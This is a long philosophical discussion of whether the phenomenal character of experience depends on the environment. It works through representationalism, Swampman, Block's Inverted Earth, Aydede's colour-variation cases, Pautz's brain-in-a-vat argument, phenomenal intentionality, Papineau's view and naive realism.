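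The second step is easier to doubt, because the character of an experience might depend on properties of the brain that nobody can introspect. In the same way, a person wearing clean spectacles notices the page and not the lenses, but how the page looks still depends on the lenses. Tye can answer that phenomenal character is what an experience is like for the subject, so nothing hidden from her can be part of it. But something hidden could still determine what the experience is like, which is all an internalist like Smart needs.

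Representationalists also argue from after-images. Suppose that Bertie sees a flash and then has a green after-image, although nothing in the room or in his brain is green. Representationalists say that he is visually representing a green blob in the room, and that there is no such blob. On this view, we do not have to suppose that he is aware of a nonphysical green thing, just as we do not have to suppose that the ancient Greeks, whose gods did not exist, worshipped something nonphysical instead. Smart had said that the experience of an orange after-image is not orange. On the representationalist view, orange is a colour that the experience presents but that nothing there has.

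Representing a colour is not enough for having an experience, however. The word "rouge" on a blackboard represents red, but there is nothing it is like to be the blackboard. Representationalists therefore add further conditions. Dretske requires the representation to belong to a sensory system. Tye requires it to be nonconceptual, roughly meaning that the subject need not have a concept of what it represents, and "poised", or ready to influence beliefs and desires.

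They also need to explain why a state of the brain represents one colour and not another. Tracking representationalists say that it represents the property that it normally detects. In Dretske's version, the account runs roughly as follows:

1. An experience has its phenomenal character because it represents a certain property, such as blue.
2. It represents blue because it is a brain state of a kind that has the function of indicating blue things.
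3. This kind of state has that function because it indicated blue things in the subject's ancestors, and natural selection favoured them for it.
4. So an experience has its character partly because of what happened to the subject's ancestors.

The appeal to functions allows for mistakes, such as a smoke alarm going off when someone makes toast. A state whose function is to indicate blue can occur when nothing blue is there, as in a hallucination, and the experience will have the same character as a correct one.

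Dretske's account turns representationalism into phenomenal externalism. If content depends on the environment or on history, and character is a matter of content, then character depends on them too. This conflicts with the intuition that duplicates must feel the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the conflict as three claims that cannot all be true:

- **Character goes with content.** Two experiences have the same phenomenal character exactly when they represent the same qualities.
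- **The content of experience is wide.** The experiences of two duplicates can represent different qualities.
- **Character is internal.** The experiences of two duplicates must have the same phenomenal character.

Suppose a tomato looks red to one duplicate and green to the other, which is possible if the content of experience is wide. If character goes with content, their experiences differ in character, but if character is internal, they do not. To avoid this contradiction, Dretske, Tye and Lycan give up the claim that character is internal, Chalmers gives up the claim that the content of experience is wide, and Block and Papineau give up the claim that character goes with content.

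Twin Earth does not show that the content of *experience* is wide. Oscar's belief may be about H2O, but his visual experience might represent only a clear, shiny liquid, which Twin Earth also has. Extending the point to colours requires a theory like Dretske's, which many externalists about belief do not accept. Burge, for example, wrote that representationalism "has long seemed to me to resist belief".

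### Swampman

In 1987, Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a dead tree in a swamp while he stood nearby. It destroys his body and, by pure coincidence, turns the tree into an exact duplicate of him. The duplicate, Swampman, walks out of the swamp, greets Davidson's friends and moves into his house. Davidson thought that Swampman could not recognise the friends, because it had never met them, and that it meant nothing by its words.

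On Dretske's account, Swampman has no experiences either. It has no ancestors, so none of its states acquired the function of indicating anything. If it puts its hand on a hot stove, it will shout and run for the cold tap as Davidson would have, but it will feel nothing.

Dretske accepted this. A similar verdict seems right for a smoke alarm that came together by chance in a swamp, since nothing gave it the function of detecting fires and it cannot give a false alarm. The verdict is much harder to believe about a creature with its hand on a hot stove. Swampman is improbable only in how he came to exist, and the intuition concerns what it is like to have a certain body and brain, which Davidson also had. So the improbability does not seem to be a reason to distrust the intuition.

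*Inverted earth* (Speaks 2009) describes a mixed view that Tye tried in 1995. For creatures that evolved, the content of experience depends on evolution. For Swampman, it may depend on what causes its states under normal conditions in its present surroundings. Swampman can then feel the stove, but its experiences depend on where it lives, which creates a problem if it moves.

### A planet with a yellow sky

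Block (1990) described a planet called Inverted Earth, where everything has the complementary colour of its counterpart here. The sky is yellow, the grass is red and the fire hydrants are green. The inhabitants speak what sounds like English, but their colour words are swapped too, so when they call the sky "blue" they mean that it is yellow.

A team of scientists drugs a woman on Earth. They put lenses in her eyes that invert colours, dye her skin so that it will still look its usual colour to her, and take her to Inverted Earth, where she replaces a counterpart who had the same job and friends. When she wakes up and looks at the yellow sky, the lenses turn its light into the kind that reached her from the blue sky on Earth. Everything looks normal to her, and when she says that the sky is very blue today, everybody agrees.

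The table shows what Block says happens when she looks at the sky. B stands for the brain state that a blue sky caused in her on Earth.

| | Before the move | The day after | Fifty years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour of the sky | Blue | Yellow | Yellow |
| Brain state | B | B | B |
| What her experience represents | A blue sky | A blue sky (wrongly) | A yellow sky (correctly) |
| Phenomenal character | The character of seeing a blue sky on Earth | The same | The same |

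Block's reason for changing the third row also applies to Oscar if he stays on Twin Earth long enough. In an example Block borrowed from Martin Davies, someone who can recognise Margaret Thatcher moves to a planet where she has a double. At first, when the newcomer sees the double and thinks "That's Thatcher", the thought is false. After many years of seeing the double and never the original, the newcomer uses the name for the double, and the thought is true. Similarly, B used to be a sign of blue things, but for fifty years only yellow things have caused it.

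If Block is right about the table, content changes while character stays the same, so experiences with the same character need not have the same content. The case also counts against the converse claim, to which a representationalist might retreat, that experiences with the same content must have the same character. The traveller's experience of the sky after fifty years represents yellow, as did her experience of a lemon before she left, but the two differ in character because the sky still looks to her the way it did on Earth.

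Block also used the case against functionalists who include things in the world in an experience's causal role. After fifty years, yellow things cause B, and B guides what the traveller does with yellow things, so B has the role that her experience of lemons used to have. If B's character has not changed, this role does not determine that character. The argument does not affect functionalists who limit the role to what happens inside the skin, because nothing there has changed.

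The swap would not work perfectly with real eyes and light. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Inverted Qualia* points out that green things tend to look darker in reddish light, so the traveller might be surprised by how the peppers look at sunset. Block replied that there could be people much like us whose eyes and surroundings didn't cause this problem. This seems fair, because a theory of what experience is should apply to those people too.

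### Does the content change?

A representationalist can keep the table's last row by denying the change in the row above it. On Dretske's account, B gets its function of indicating blue from the history of the traveller's ancestors, which her move to another planet does not change. So for the rest of her life the sky will look blue to her, and she will be wrong about its colour.

If Block and Davies are right about the traveller's words and thoughts, then after fifty years she would correctly believe that the sky is yellow but still misperceive it as blue. Macpherson argued in 2005 that this sort of mismatch makes Inverted Earth more damaging to externalist representationalists than people had thought. Speaks replies that her colour beliefs may get their contents from her experiences, in which case the contents of both stay the same. This is consistent with Twin Earth, since an externalist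 about "water" need not be an externalist about "blue". But the traveller would then be mistaken about the colour of nearly everything, although she gets on perfectly well with people who are not mistaken.

Dretske's answer also depends on his account of Swampman. Tye's mixed view was meant to avoid that account, but Block pointed out that Swampman could move to Inverted Earth as well. Swampman has no ancestors to keep its contents fixed, so they should change after the move, and the original problem returns. By 2000, Tye had proposed that the best conditions for seeing, for both Swampman and an ordinary person, are those on Earth without lenses, so both are wrong about the sky after the move. Speaks asks what Tye would say about a duplicate that comes into existence on Inverted Earth with the lenses already in its eyes. It has never been on Earth, and it is hard to see why conditions there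 should determine what its experiences represent.

### Could the character change without her noticing?

The other way to save representationalism is to accept that the content changes and say that the character changes with it. Harman held this view himself and invented Inverted Earth in 1982 to illustrate it, although his version gave the lenses to an inhabitant of the planet. He thought the sky would look orange to this person and blue to people on Earth, even though the same thing was going on in their brains.

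Lycan and Tye have responded to the objection that anyone would notice if the sky turned from blue to yellow. They argue that the traveller's memories would change too. When she remembers the sky of her childhood, she thinks of it as having "this colour", and by now "this colour" refers to yellow, so she compares a yellow sky with a memory of a yellow sky and finds no difference. Lycan adds that the change could be too gradual to notice, and Tye adds that people partly reconstruct their memories using the concepts they have now.

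If the change is gradual, it is unclear how the sky looks to her in between. It cannot go from looking blue to looking green to looking yellow, because on a representationalist view her experience would then have to represent green, and nothing in the story makes it do so. Tye thought this problem was serious enough to give up the view that character changes with a move, but Lycan was not worried by it.

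Bartlett makes a simpler criticism in *On the correct treatment of Inverted Earth*. The arguments about memory show at most that she would not notice if the character of her experience changed. They give no reason to think that it does change. Someone who claimed that everything doubles in size each night could explain why nobody notices, but would still need evidence for the doubling.

Bartlett also argues that the externalist must say that no possible creature could notice the change, however good its eyes and memory, and not just that the traveller misses it. Suppose the scientists have improved Kay's vision and memory so much that she would notice the slightest change in how things look. If she says that tomatoes look different now, something in her body must have changed to make her say so, and an internalist can attribute the new character to that bodily change. Many philosophers accept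 that no possible creature could notice the corresponding change in Oscar's thoughts of water, but this is harder to accept about the colour of the sky.

### Did Block assume what he wanted to prove?

Lycan accused Block of assuming internalism. In the table, the brain state and the phenomenal character are each the same in every column, and someone might suspect that Block treated the character as constant only because the brain state is. If so, the case could hardly be evidence that character is internal.

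In 1994, however, Block explained that he was relying instead on the claim that the traveller notices no difference. Robert Stalnaker made the similar point that if someone told her she had moved to Inverted Earth, she could not say when. Block's premise is that people notice a complete reversal in how colours look to them. An externalist can reject this premise, but it does not mention brains.

Still, Block's argument needs the traveller's memory to be reliable, and an externalist thinks that the move has altered her memories. Block and his critics, Lycan and Tye, each accused the other side of begging the question on this point. Bartlett thinks the externalist loses this exchange. Putnam's story persuades even people with no prior theory of the matter that duplicates can have different beliefs. Inverted Earth is supposed to persuade people about experiences in the same way, and most who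 hear it agree with Block.

An externalist could reply that transparency, not the story, is the reason to believe that the character has changed. If the character of an experience is just the colour it presents, and the colour has changed, then the character has changed, whatever the traveller remembers. But this argument needs both the strong transparency claim and Tye's two hypotheses. Someone who finds those merely plausible, and finds it obvious that the sky looks the same to the traveller, has more reason to give up one of the hypotheses than to accept the change.

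### Sam, Kim and Eve

Dretske's reply to Inverted Earth works for a single lifetime, but the functions of brain states can change over many generations. Aydede uses this possibility against him in a working draft, *What Constitutes Phenomenal Character?* (2025). Aydede first asks what an externalist can mean by saying that a colour in the world "constitutes" the character of an experience.

He imagines a woman called Sam looking at a blue ball. After five seconds God removes the ball but keeps her brain in the same state, so that she hallucinates a ball just like it. Five seconds later God puts a different blue ball in its place, then removes that one, and finally brings back the first. Sam notices nothing during these 25 seconds. Representationalists hold that her experience has the same character throughout, because it represents a blue ball throughout. So the blueness of the first ball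 cannot be part of its character, since for much of the time that ball is not there. (Naive realists, who think that the objects we see are constituents of our experiences, would deny that the hallucinations have the same character.)

According to Aydede, a representationalist must therefore mean that the character of Sam's experience consists in *representing* blue, which is a property of the experience and not of the ball. He finds Tye's claim that the character just is the colour completely obscure. On Tye's view, blue is a physical property of surfaces, a way of reflecting light. That property stays the same whether or not Sam is looking at anything, so its constancy explains nothing about her experience. Aydede's complaint about Tye's wording is reasonable, but it doesn't refute Dretske's account.

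Aydede's main argument against Dretske starts from the fact that people with normal colour vision disagree about particular shades. In a 1968 experiment reported by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 50 people picked the light that looked pure green to them, with no trace of blue or yellow. Their choices ranged from 490 to 520 nanometres. A light only 15 nanometres from a person's pure green looks distinctly bluish or yellowish to them, so many of these people must have experienced the same light differently.

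Aydede adds two more people, Kim and Eve, and has all three look at a pure blue chip. Kim's eyes are slightly unusual because of a genetic fault, and the chip causes a state in her whose function is to indicate purplish blue. Eve's brain is organised like Kim's and goes into the same state, but her ancestors evolved separately, and in them that state acquired the function of indicating pure blue.

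| | Brain state | What the state represents | How she describes the chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam | 1 | Pure blue (correctly) | Pure blue |
| Kim | 2 | Purplish blue (wrongly) | Slightly purplish blue |
| Eve | 2 | Pure blue (correctly) | Slightly purplish blue, according to Aydede |

If experiences with the same content have the same character, Eve's experience has the same character as Sam's. But Eve's brain and behaviour are like Kim's, so she will presumably describe the chip as Kim does. Aydede concludes that her experience is like Kim's too. Sam and Eve would then both represent the same colour correctly, but their experiences would differ in character.

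Eve's choices, as well as her words, suggest that her experience is like Kim's. An externalist might object that the words are poor evidence, since Norma and Abby use the same words and have different experiences. But if someone asks Eve to find a blue with no red in it, she will pass over this chip and choose the one that Kim would choose. To insist that her experience is just like Sam's, we would have to say that she sees a pure blue and cannot help taking it for a mixture. That is possible, but only someone who already accepted the theory would believe it.

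Aydede considers two other ways out. One is to deny that two groups of people could evolve in these different ways. This may well be true of human history, but a theory of what phenomenal character *is* has to cover possible cases as well as actual ones. The other, suggested by Alex Byrne and David Hilbert, is that the chip really is both pure blue and purplish blue, and different people see different colours of the chip. This might be tolerable for two similar shades. But people vary so much that the same chip may look pure blue to one person and almost pure green to another. It would then have both colours, along with several more, and most people would never see most of them.

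In place of externalism, Aydede proposes that an experience of colour may need to belong to a system whose function is to indicate colours, but that the system's internal structure determines the character of each state. On this view, Eve's experience is like Kim's because they are in the same state of the same kind of system, whatever colour that state represents in each. In *Internal constraints for phenomenal externalists*, Dalbey and Saad propose that external features still help to determine character, because brain states track general properties such as being blue, but that internal structure determines the particular shade a person experiences.

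Aydede calls his proposal internalist, and it gives the intuitive answer about Eve, but it may not do so about Swampman. If a sensory system must have a function before any of its states can have a character, and it can get that function only through evolution, then Swampman still feels nothing when it touches the stove. An internalist who wants Swampman to feel the burn has to give up one of those two conditions.

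## A brain in a vat that seems to see a tomato

Swampman has a body, a house and friends, but if internal duplicates must have the same experiences, a creature needs very little of this to have an experience. Pautz takes the idea to its limit in *How Can Brains in Vats Experience a Spatial World?* A person is looking at a round tomato on a white background. Elsewhere, by chance, a duplicate of part of this person's brain comes into existence and spends five minutes in the same state as the original. It has no eyes, limbs or ancestors, and no tomato has ever affected it. Philosophers call such a thing a brain in a vat, though it doesn't need a vat and could be floating in space.

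The duplicate includes only what the experience requires. Following Ned Block, Pautz asks what a person could lose and still have the experience. A completely paralysed person can have it, so the duplicate doesn't need the parts that control muscles. Direct stimulation of the visual cortex could cause it, so the duplicate doesn't need eyes either. But a piece of visual cortex alone in a bottle would presumably have no experiences, and Block suspects that feedback loops and connections between the cortex and the upper brain stem are also necessary.

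If phenomenal internalism is true, being this brain is just like being the person, and something red and round seems to be there. Block says that such a brain would be "tricked", because nothing round is in front of it. Nothing inside it is round either, since the brain process that makes a tomato look round is not itself round. So it is puzzling how roundness comes into the brain's experience.

### From the experience to roundness

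Pautz turns the puzzle into an argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Suppose that phenomenal internalism is true. Then the brain has the same experience as the person.
2. Anyone who has this experience has an experience as of something round, which matches the world only if something round is there.
3. So the brain is related to the property of being round. It has an experience that matches the world only if something has that property. Pautz calls this relation "phenomenal representation".
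4. The brain has no physical or functional relation to roundness that could be phenomenal representation.
5. So if phenomenal internalism is true, phenomenal representation does not reduce to any physical or functional relation.

Pautz favours internalism and is not trying to refute it. But the conclusion is awkward for philosophers who, like Smart, identify experiences with brain processes because they want a simple physical account of the mind.

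An experience can match the world, in the sense used in step 2, without being a case of seeing. If someone hallucinates a tomato, and by luck there is a real tomato just where they seem to see one, the hallucination matches the world, but they do not see the real tomato.

Pautz supports step 2 by contrasting the experience with a sentence. The words "a round thing is present" could have meant that a triangular thing is present, if English had developed differently. But it seems impossible for someone to have exactly the tomato experience and for it to be as of a triangle moving to the right. Step 2 also explains why the brain is tricked. If its experience were not as of anything, it could hardly be wrong about its surroundings.

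He then tests step 2 on an imagined planet where tomatoes are slightly egg-shaped. The people there are wired so that these tomatoes cause the experience that round ones cause in us. According to step 2, their experience is as of something round, so they are all under a mild illusion about the shape of tomatoes. David Chalmers instead thinks that modern physics leaves little room for the simple shapes we seem to see, so no tomato on either planet is round in quite the way that experience presents. One reason to doubt both verdicts is that the people on the other planet handle tomatoes every day without difficulty, which suggests that their experience represents the egg shape correctly. But then the same experience would be as of different shapes on the two planets, and step 2 would be false.

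The case for step 4 is stronger. On Dretske's or Tye's account, a person's brain state represents roundness because round things normally cause it. Round things would also have caused the vat brain's state if the brain had been connected to eyes in the usual way. But triangles would have caused that state if the connections had been different, and so would patterns of bits if the brain had been connected to a computer. Evolution determines which connections are normal for a person, but nothing determines this for a brain without ancestors.

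Behaviour doesn't help specify the character of the brain's experience either. Pautz remarks that if you throw a tomato at the brain, "it will just sit there", whereas a person who sees a tomato can reach for it, or draw a circle when asked what shape it is.

A physicalist could define phenomenal representation with a very long list. A subject represents a property if the subject is in brain state N and the property is roundness, or is in brain state N1 and the property is squareness, and so on. The brain in the vat is in state N, so by this definition it represents roundness. Pautz objects that creatures with quite different brains might represent properties that are not on the list. We could make the list longer, but his second objection is that many different lists would give the same results for human beings and different results for some alien. Our use of the words "is aware of" would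 not determine which list was correct, so there would be no fact about whether the alien was aware of shapes or of something else. Since what it is like to be the alien presumably depends on this, there would be no definite fact about that either, which Pautz finds absurd.

### Pautz's way out

Pautz suggests that internalists should accept the conclusion and can do so without giving up physicalism. An apple is coloured because it is red (its being red *grounds* its being coloured), but being coloured is not the same property as being red, since lemons are coloured too. Similarly, a brain state could ground the representation of roundness without being identical to it. The experience would still be identical with the brain state, as Smart thought, and anything in that state would represent roundness because it is in that state.

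Pautz uses an example about mass to answer the objection that a relation to roundness must have something to do with round things. An object's mass is enough to relate it to a number, the number of grams it contains. A 1,000-gram sack of flour need not interact with the number 1,000 to be related to it. Bourget (2019), in *Relational vs adverbial conceptions of phenomenal intentionality*, uses the same kind of example to show that being a relation to something abstract does not make an experience depend on the environment.

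The comparison works only up to a point. The sack goes with 1,000 and not with 500 because people chose the gram as a unit, and the rest follows. But nothing seems to explain why one pattern of firing in the brain goes with roundness and another with squareness. Pautz admits that these connections look like additional basic principles, and that it is odd for certain brain states to ground a further relation when the equally complicated states of a car engine do not. He hopes the connections will look more systematic when we know more about the brain, so that scientists could look at a brain and work out which shapes it represents. However, scientists who do this today begin with people who are looking at known shapes. Their success would not show that the same patterns represent the same shapes in a brain that has never been connected to anything.

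The brain also seems to see something red, which raises the problem of where the redness is. Tye can say that it is a property of tomatoes. Block thinks it is a property of the experience, which for him is a state of the brain. But the redness seems to fill a round area, and it is strange that a property of something that isn't round would seem to do that. Other internalists, including Chalmers, think that nothing in the world has the redness we seem to see.

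### Three answers

Philosophers who reject or accept different steps of the argument give different answers about the brain:

| View | Does the brain have the person's experience? | Is the experience as of something round? |
|---|---|---|
| Phenomenal intentionality | Yes | Yes, by its own nature |
| Papineau's qualitative view | Yes | No |
| Tracking representationalism | No | There is no such experience |

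Tracking representationalists reject step 1 of the argument. The brain tracks nothing, so they can say that it has no experiences, as Dretske said of Swampman. Tye has suggested that we can know this without doing any science. Pautz disagrees because he thinks nobody can deduce whether a thing has experiences from a purely physical description of it.

Pautz thinks the experience of shape provides the best argument for tracking theorists. They can easily explain why a person who sees a tomato has an experience as of something round rather than square, because round things normally cause the person's brain state. Internalists need a different explanation, and the grounding view is only that the brain state and the experience are connected. On a tracking theory, however, a description of the brain alone could not specify the character of the person's experience. A full account would have to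 mention the shape and colour the experience represents, though it need not mention any particular tomato.

### Experiences that point beyond themselves

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Intentionality* describes the view in the first row of the table as a "consciousness first" approach. Defenders of phenomenal intentionality hold that an experience is about something because of what it is like, whereas Dretske and Tye explain what an experience is like by what it represents.

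Horgan and Tienson (2002) argue that the phenomenal character of an experience is enough to determine what would make it accurate. They compare phenomenal duplicates, two subjects whose whole lives are exactly alike in phenomenal character. Your phenomenal duplicate might be a brain in a vat. Suppose you both seem to see a picture hanging crooked. Each experience is accurate only if there is a picture there and it is crooked. You might fetch a spirit level and find that the picture is straight and the wall uneven. Your duplicate would seem to fetch one and make the same discovery.

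Horgan and Tienson can still accept much of what Putnam and Burge said about content. If Alfred and Bertrand look at two different barns and each says "That's an old barn", the truth of each statement depends on the barn its speaker is looking at. But in another sense the two statements have the same truth condition, that the speaker is looking at a real barn and it is old. Horgan and Tienson think that phenomenal character determines this shared condition, and that the actual barn then determines the condition that differs between the speakers. A brain in a vat can have a thought that purports to be about Bill Clinton, but the thought is about nobody because the brain has never been related to him in the right way.

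To conclude that this kind of content is narrow, Horgan and Tienson need to show that phenomenal character is internal. They argue that the world affects our experience only by affecting our sense organs, which send signals to the brain, so the same signals would produce the same experience even without the world. An externalist can accept this causal story and still say that experience is like sunburn, which depends on the sun even though the sun acts only through the radiation that reaches the skin. To rule this out, Horgan and Tienson need the intuition that duplicates must feel the same.

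Critics also question the other half of the argument. Bailey and Richards (2013), in *Horgan and Tienson on phenomenology and intentionality*, argue that nobody has established that phenomenal and intentional states vary together as the argument requires. They are especially doubtful about thoughts that go beyond perception. *Phenomenology and Perceptual Content* (2019) adds that Horgan and Tienson are not clear enough about what kind of content phenomenal character is supposed to determine. Their crooked picture example does not remove this doubt, because it relies on how natural it is to say that the duplicate's experience is wrong unless there is a picture.

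Loar makes a more cautious claim in *Phenomenal Intentionality as the Basis of Mental Content*. Suppose somebody shows you a series of indistinguishable lemons, and you think "that's yellow" about each one. Afterwards you learn that some were hallucinations, produced by wires attached to your head. Loar thinks it natural to say that all your thoughts presented their objects in the same way. The thoughts can't all share a relation to a lemon, because in some cases there was no lemon. Loar calls what they do share "directedness", and says it belongs to how an experience presents things rather than to what it presents.

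Loar agrees with externalists that what a thought refers to depends on the thinker's surroundings. He even doubts that an isolated brain could have concepts that refer to spatial relations. Our concept of a straight line depends partly on our pointing to lines that we see, and the brain sees nothing. So he could accept that the brain's experience purports to present something without accepting step 3, which relates the brain to roundness itself. He then doesn't have to posit an irreducible relation, but directedness is hard for him to explain, because he can say little more than that we recognise it in our own experience.

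Bourget prefers the relational version. When he introspects an experience of a red ball, he finds something he can describe only with a phrase like "a red ball". "Red" and "ball" name properties of things around us, not of mental states. He infers that the experience is a relation to those properties. The experience doesn't require an actual ball, just as someone can truthfully say "I ordered a red ball" when the shop has none.

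This seems to move from how we describe a state to what the state is, and the kilogram example showed that such a step can fail. Bourget answers that he is describing what the experience is like, not something it happens to be connected with, such as its usual cause. He says it could not have been like that without being an experience of a red ball. If he is right, the kilogram is a poor comparison. An opponent will disagree, saying that "red ball" merely picks out the experience for other people who have seen red balls.

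Those who think the brain alone determines which shapes we seem to see face another problem. Tomatoes really are roughly round, and Pautz asks why the shapes our brains happen to present should match the shapes things have. Tracking theorists can easily answer that our brain states represent the shapes that normally cause them. Chalmers avoids the question by denying that things have those shapes. Terence Horgan, who thinks they do, has to find another explanation or treat the match as luck.

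On any version of phenomenal intentionality, we can describe the character of the brain's experience without mentioning an actual tomato or anything else in the brain's surroundings, but we cannot leave out what the experience purports to present. In *Transparent Experience and the Availability of Qualia*, Loar rejects "raw qualia", qualities that would be what they are even if the experience did not purport to represent anything. He finds he cannot form an idea of a purely visual field with no objects or spaces in it. The grounding view allows one exception, because if the experience is identical with a brain state, a scientist could identify it without mentioning roundness, although anyone who had the experience would still seem to see something round.

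### Papineau and his critics

Papineau accepts step 1 and rejects step 2. He compares experiences with sentences such as "Elvis once visited Paris". The marks that make up this sentence represent a visit to Paris, but they could have meant something else, or nothing. In the same way, the person's experience represents a tomato because tomatoes usually cause such experiences, which then guide what people do with tomatoes. The brain has exactly the same experience, but there it represents nothing. Block thinks that an experience has some "mental paint" in addition to what it represents, whereas Papineau says "it's all paint".

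Papineau still has to explain why something seems to be there, and he borrows part of his explanation from Katalin Farkas. Some parts of our visual experience form stable clusters that behave predictably and do not simply move when we do. Papineau calls these clusters "quasi-objects", so the experience of a tomato contains a quasi-tomato. He thinks it is a confusion to identify the quasi-tomato with the tomato itself when there is one, and with a nonexistent tomato when there isn't. The quasi-tomato exists whenever the experience occurs, but the tomato may not, so they cannot be the same thing.

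Loar called experience "paint that points" because its structure inclines us to treat it as directed at something beyond itself. Papineau agrees that we have this inclination, but he does not think this makes an experience point at anything.

Papineau reports that Pautz, in his commentary on Papineau's book, returned to the experience of shape with the example of experiencing a round orange moving to the right. Pautz claimed that a correct account of what it is to have this experience must mention being round and moving to the right, just as an account of the Japanese flag must mention a circle.

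Papineau replies that space in experience is more confusing than it seems. If an orange is in front of you and a white box is some distance behind it and to its right, many people would say that the orange part of the experience is to the left of the box part, but far fewer would say that the box part is further away from them. The moon looks much bigger near the horizon than overhead, yet a coin held at arm's length that exactly covers it in one position also exactly covers it in the other. So we cannot simply say that the moon takes up more room in our experience when it looks bigger.

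These examples are good evidence that parts of an experience do not literally have shapes and positions. Pautz never said that they do, however, and Papineau acknowledges this. Pautz's claim is only that the experience *represents* something round. Papineau's main argument against that kind of claim is about causes:

1. Having a conscious experience is a concrete event with causes and effects.
2. Representing something is a relation to something abstract, such as a property that nothing nearby may have, and such relations cannot be causes or effects.
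3. So having a conscious experience is not the same as representing something.

Alex Byrne doubts the second premise. He says that if there are three explosions, we can explain why someone heard three noises by mentioning the number three. Papineau answers that the number does not cause anything, and that the cause is that there was an explosion, then another, then another, and no more. This seems right about numbers, and physicists can often replace a description that mentions numbers with one that mentions only the quantities.

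But the argument does not apply to the grounding view that Pautz recommends to identity theorists. On that view, the experience is a brain state with ordinary causes and effects, and it grounds the representation of roundness but is not identical to it. An identity theorist could therefore accept Papineau's conclusion and still hold that nothing could have this experience without representing something round. Papineau also complains that this connection is "a kind of magic", since nobody explains why the brain state should represent roundness. That complaint is fair, but Pautz has already admitted that the connection may be basic.

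Papineau has more trouble with the intuition that the brain is mistaken. Angela Mendelovici, another critic, agrees with him that experiences do not by themselves determine which conditions in the outside world would make them true. She imagines a brain in a vat connected to a computer. A certain state of the computer regularly causes in the brain the experience that yellow balls cause in us. If experiences represent only by being correlated with things, this experience represents that state of the computer and is usually correct. Even the brain's thought "I am not a brain in a vat" would be true. Yet the brain seems badly wrong about something, so Mendelovici concludes that its experiences must also represent in a more basic way.

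Papineau shares the intuition but cannot see what this other kind of representation would be. Presumably it is not resemblance, since Mendelovici does not think that the outside world resembles our experience. An experience might represent whatever has the power to cause it, but the computer has that power too, so the brain would still be right. Papineau adds only that theories like his have various ways to deal with the intuition. One possibility is that when people imagine being the brain, they imagine having their own experiences, which represent yellow balls, and then notice that there are no yellow balls in the brain's surroundings.

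He has a better answer to Byrne's earlier objection that the chance-formed brain could not be inclined to believe in a yellow ball. The brain has states that match the beliefs of its normal counterpart. Its experiences may be connected to these states just as a person's experiences are connected to beliefs, even though neither the experiences nor the belief-like states represent anything.

If Papineau is right, one could describe the experience's character without mentioning any object. He marks the intrinsic properties of experiences with a star, so a person who sees something yellow has the property yellow*. Byrne objects that a person who sees a yellow banana next to a yellow lemon is only one person, and can have yellow* only once. Papineau replies that this person has one complicated property, something like *yellow\*-banana\*-next\*-to\*-yellow\*-lemon\**.

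Papineau uses the stars to mark a property of the person, not of the fruit. But a reader understands "yellow\*" only by thinking of what it is like to see yellow things, so the term is still a relational description of an intrinsic property, as "one kilogram" once was. Pautz objects that if "round\*" names a feature of some neurons, as a physicalist must think, it names something quite unlike roundness. Papineau can agree, since he holds that an experience can represent round things without being like roundness in any way.

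### The tomato as part of the experience

Naive realists hold that when a person looks at a tomato, the tomato itself is a constituent of the experience. They can still accept that the brain affects what the experience is like. Raleigh, in *Visual Acquaintance, Action & The Explanatory Gap*, compares seeing with a car crash. The violence of a crash depends on what both cars are like and how they meet, so it does not belong to either car alone. Raleigh suggests that the character of seeing something might similarly belong to the whole interaction between a person and an object. Someone who looks at a penny from an angle is aware of both its round shape and how that shape looks from there.

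According to naive realists, the brain in the vat cannot have the person's experience, because there is no tomato for it to see. They usually combine this view with disjunctivism, which holds that seeing a tomato and having a matching hallucination are different kinds of state. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, disjunctivists deny that the two share a common component. So naive realists reject step 1 of Pautz's argument, as Dretske and Tye do, but for a different reason. Dretske holds that a person's hallucination of a tomato has the same character as seeing one, because both represent the same properties, whereas naive realists hold that the two can at most seem the same.

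Papineau finds this implausible. He thinks it makes no good sense to say that two experiences differ in what they are like when introspection cannot reveal the difference. He also points out that someone can watch a star explode thousands of years after it happened, and it is hard to see how an event that ended so long ago could be part of a present experience. He adds that similarities among our experiences seem to follow similarities in the brain more closely than similarities among the objects.

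### Screening off

The best-known objection to naive realism concerns hallucinations that have the same immediate cause as perceptions. Suppose a woman sees a tomato on Monday. On Tuesday there is no tomato, but a surgeon puts her brain into exactly the state it was in on Monday, and she hallucinates one. The objection goes as follows:

1. On Tuesday the brain state is enough, without a tomato, to give her a certain kind of experience. Call it H.
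2. She was in the same brain state on Monday, so she had an experience of kind H then too.
3. On Tuesday, having H is enough to explain why it is for her just as if a tomato were there.
4. So having H is also enough to explain this on Monday.
5. The tomato therefore adds nothing to the explanation of what Monday's experience was like.

One factor *screens off* another if, once the first is present, the second makes no further difference. If a bulb is getting enough current, its light is the same whether the current comes from a battery or the mains. The objection is that H screens off the tomato in the same way. If so, naive realists can still say that the woman saw a tomato on Monday, but not that the tomato explains what seeing it was like, as their theory was meant to show.

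A naive realist could try to deny step 2 by claiming that H occurs only when there is no tomato. That would be strange, because the same brain state would then produce H on Tuesday but not on Monday. Martin (2004), in *The limits of self-awareness*, instead allows that H occurs on both days but gives an unusual account of what H is. He holds that all we can say about the character of Tuesday's hallucination is that the woman cannot tell it apart, by introspection, from seeing a tomato. Pelling (2011), in *Characterizing hallucination epistemically*, explains that philosophers, following Martin, usually take this to mean that she cannot know, just by reflecting on her experience, that she is not seeing a tomato.

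The same is trivially true on Monday, because she is seeing a tomato and so cannot know that she isn't. H is therefore present on both days, as the objection requires. Martin denies that this makes the tomato irrelevant, because any explanation that appeals to H depends on the explanation we would give if she were really seeing a tomato.

A bank robbery shows how this could work. A clerk gives money to a robber who has a toy gun because she cannot distinguish it from a real one. Trivially, she also cannot distinguish a real gun from a real gun. The toy and the real gun therefore share the feature of being indistinguishable to her from a real gun, and this feature is enough to explain why she hands over the money when the gun is a toy. But the toy frightens her only because of what real guns do, so their danger still helps explain why clerks hand over money. Martin claims that hallucinations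 depend on perceptions in a similar way, so step 4 does not follow from step 3.

This clever reply blocks the objection, but it leaves a very thin account of hallucination. A dog can presumably hallucinate a rabbit, but it may be unable to know anything by reflecting on its experiences. Someone in a dreamless sleep cannot know by introspection that she is not seeing a tomato, yet she is not hallucinating one. Martin answers that we should ask what introspection could reveal about the state, not what a particular subject can work out. This raises the question of what introspection could find in the woman's state but not in the sleeper's. An internalist would say that it is the phenomenal character of her experience, which is what Martin wanted to explain.

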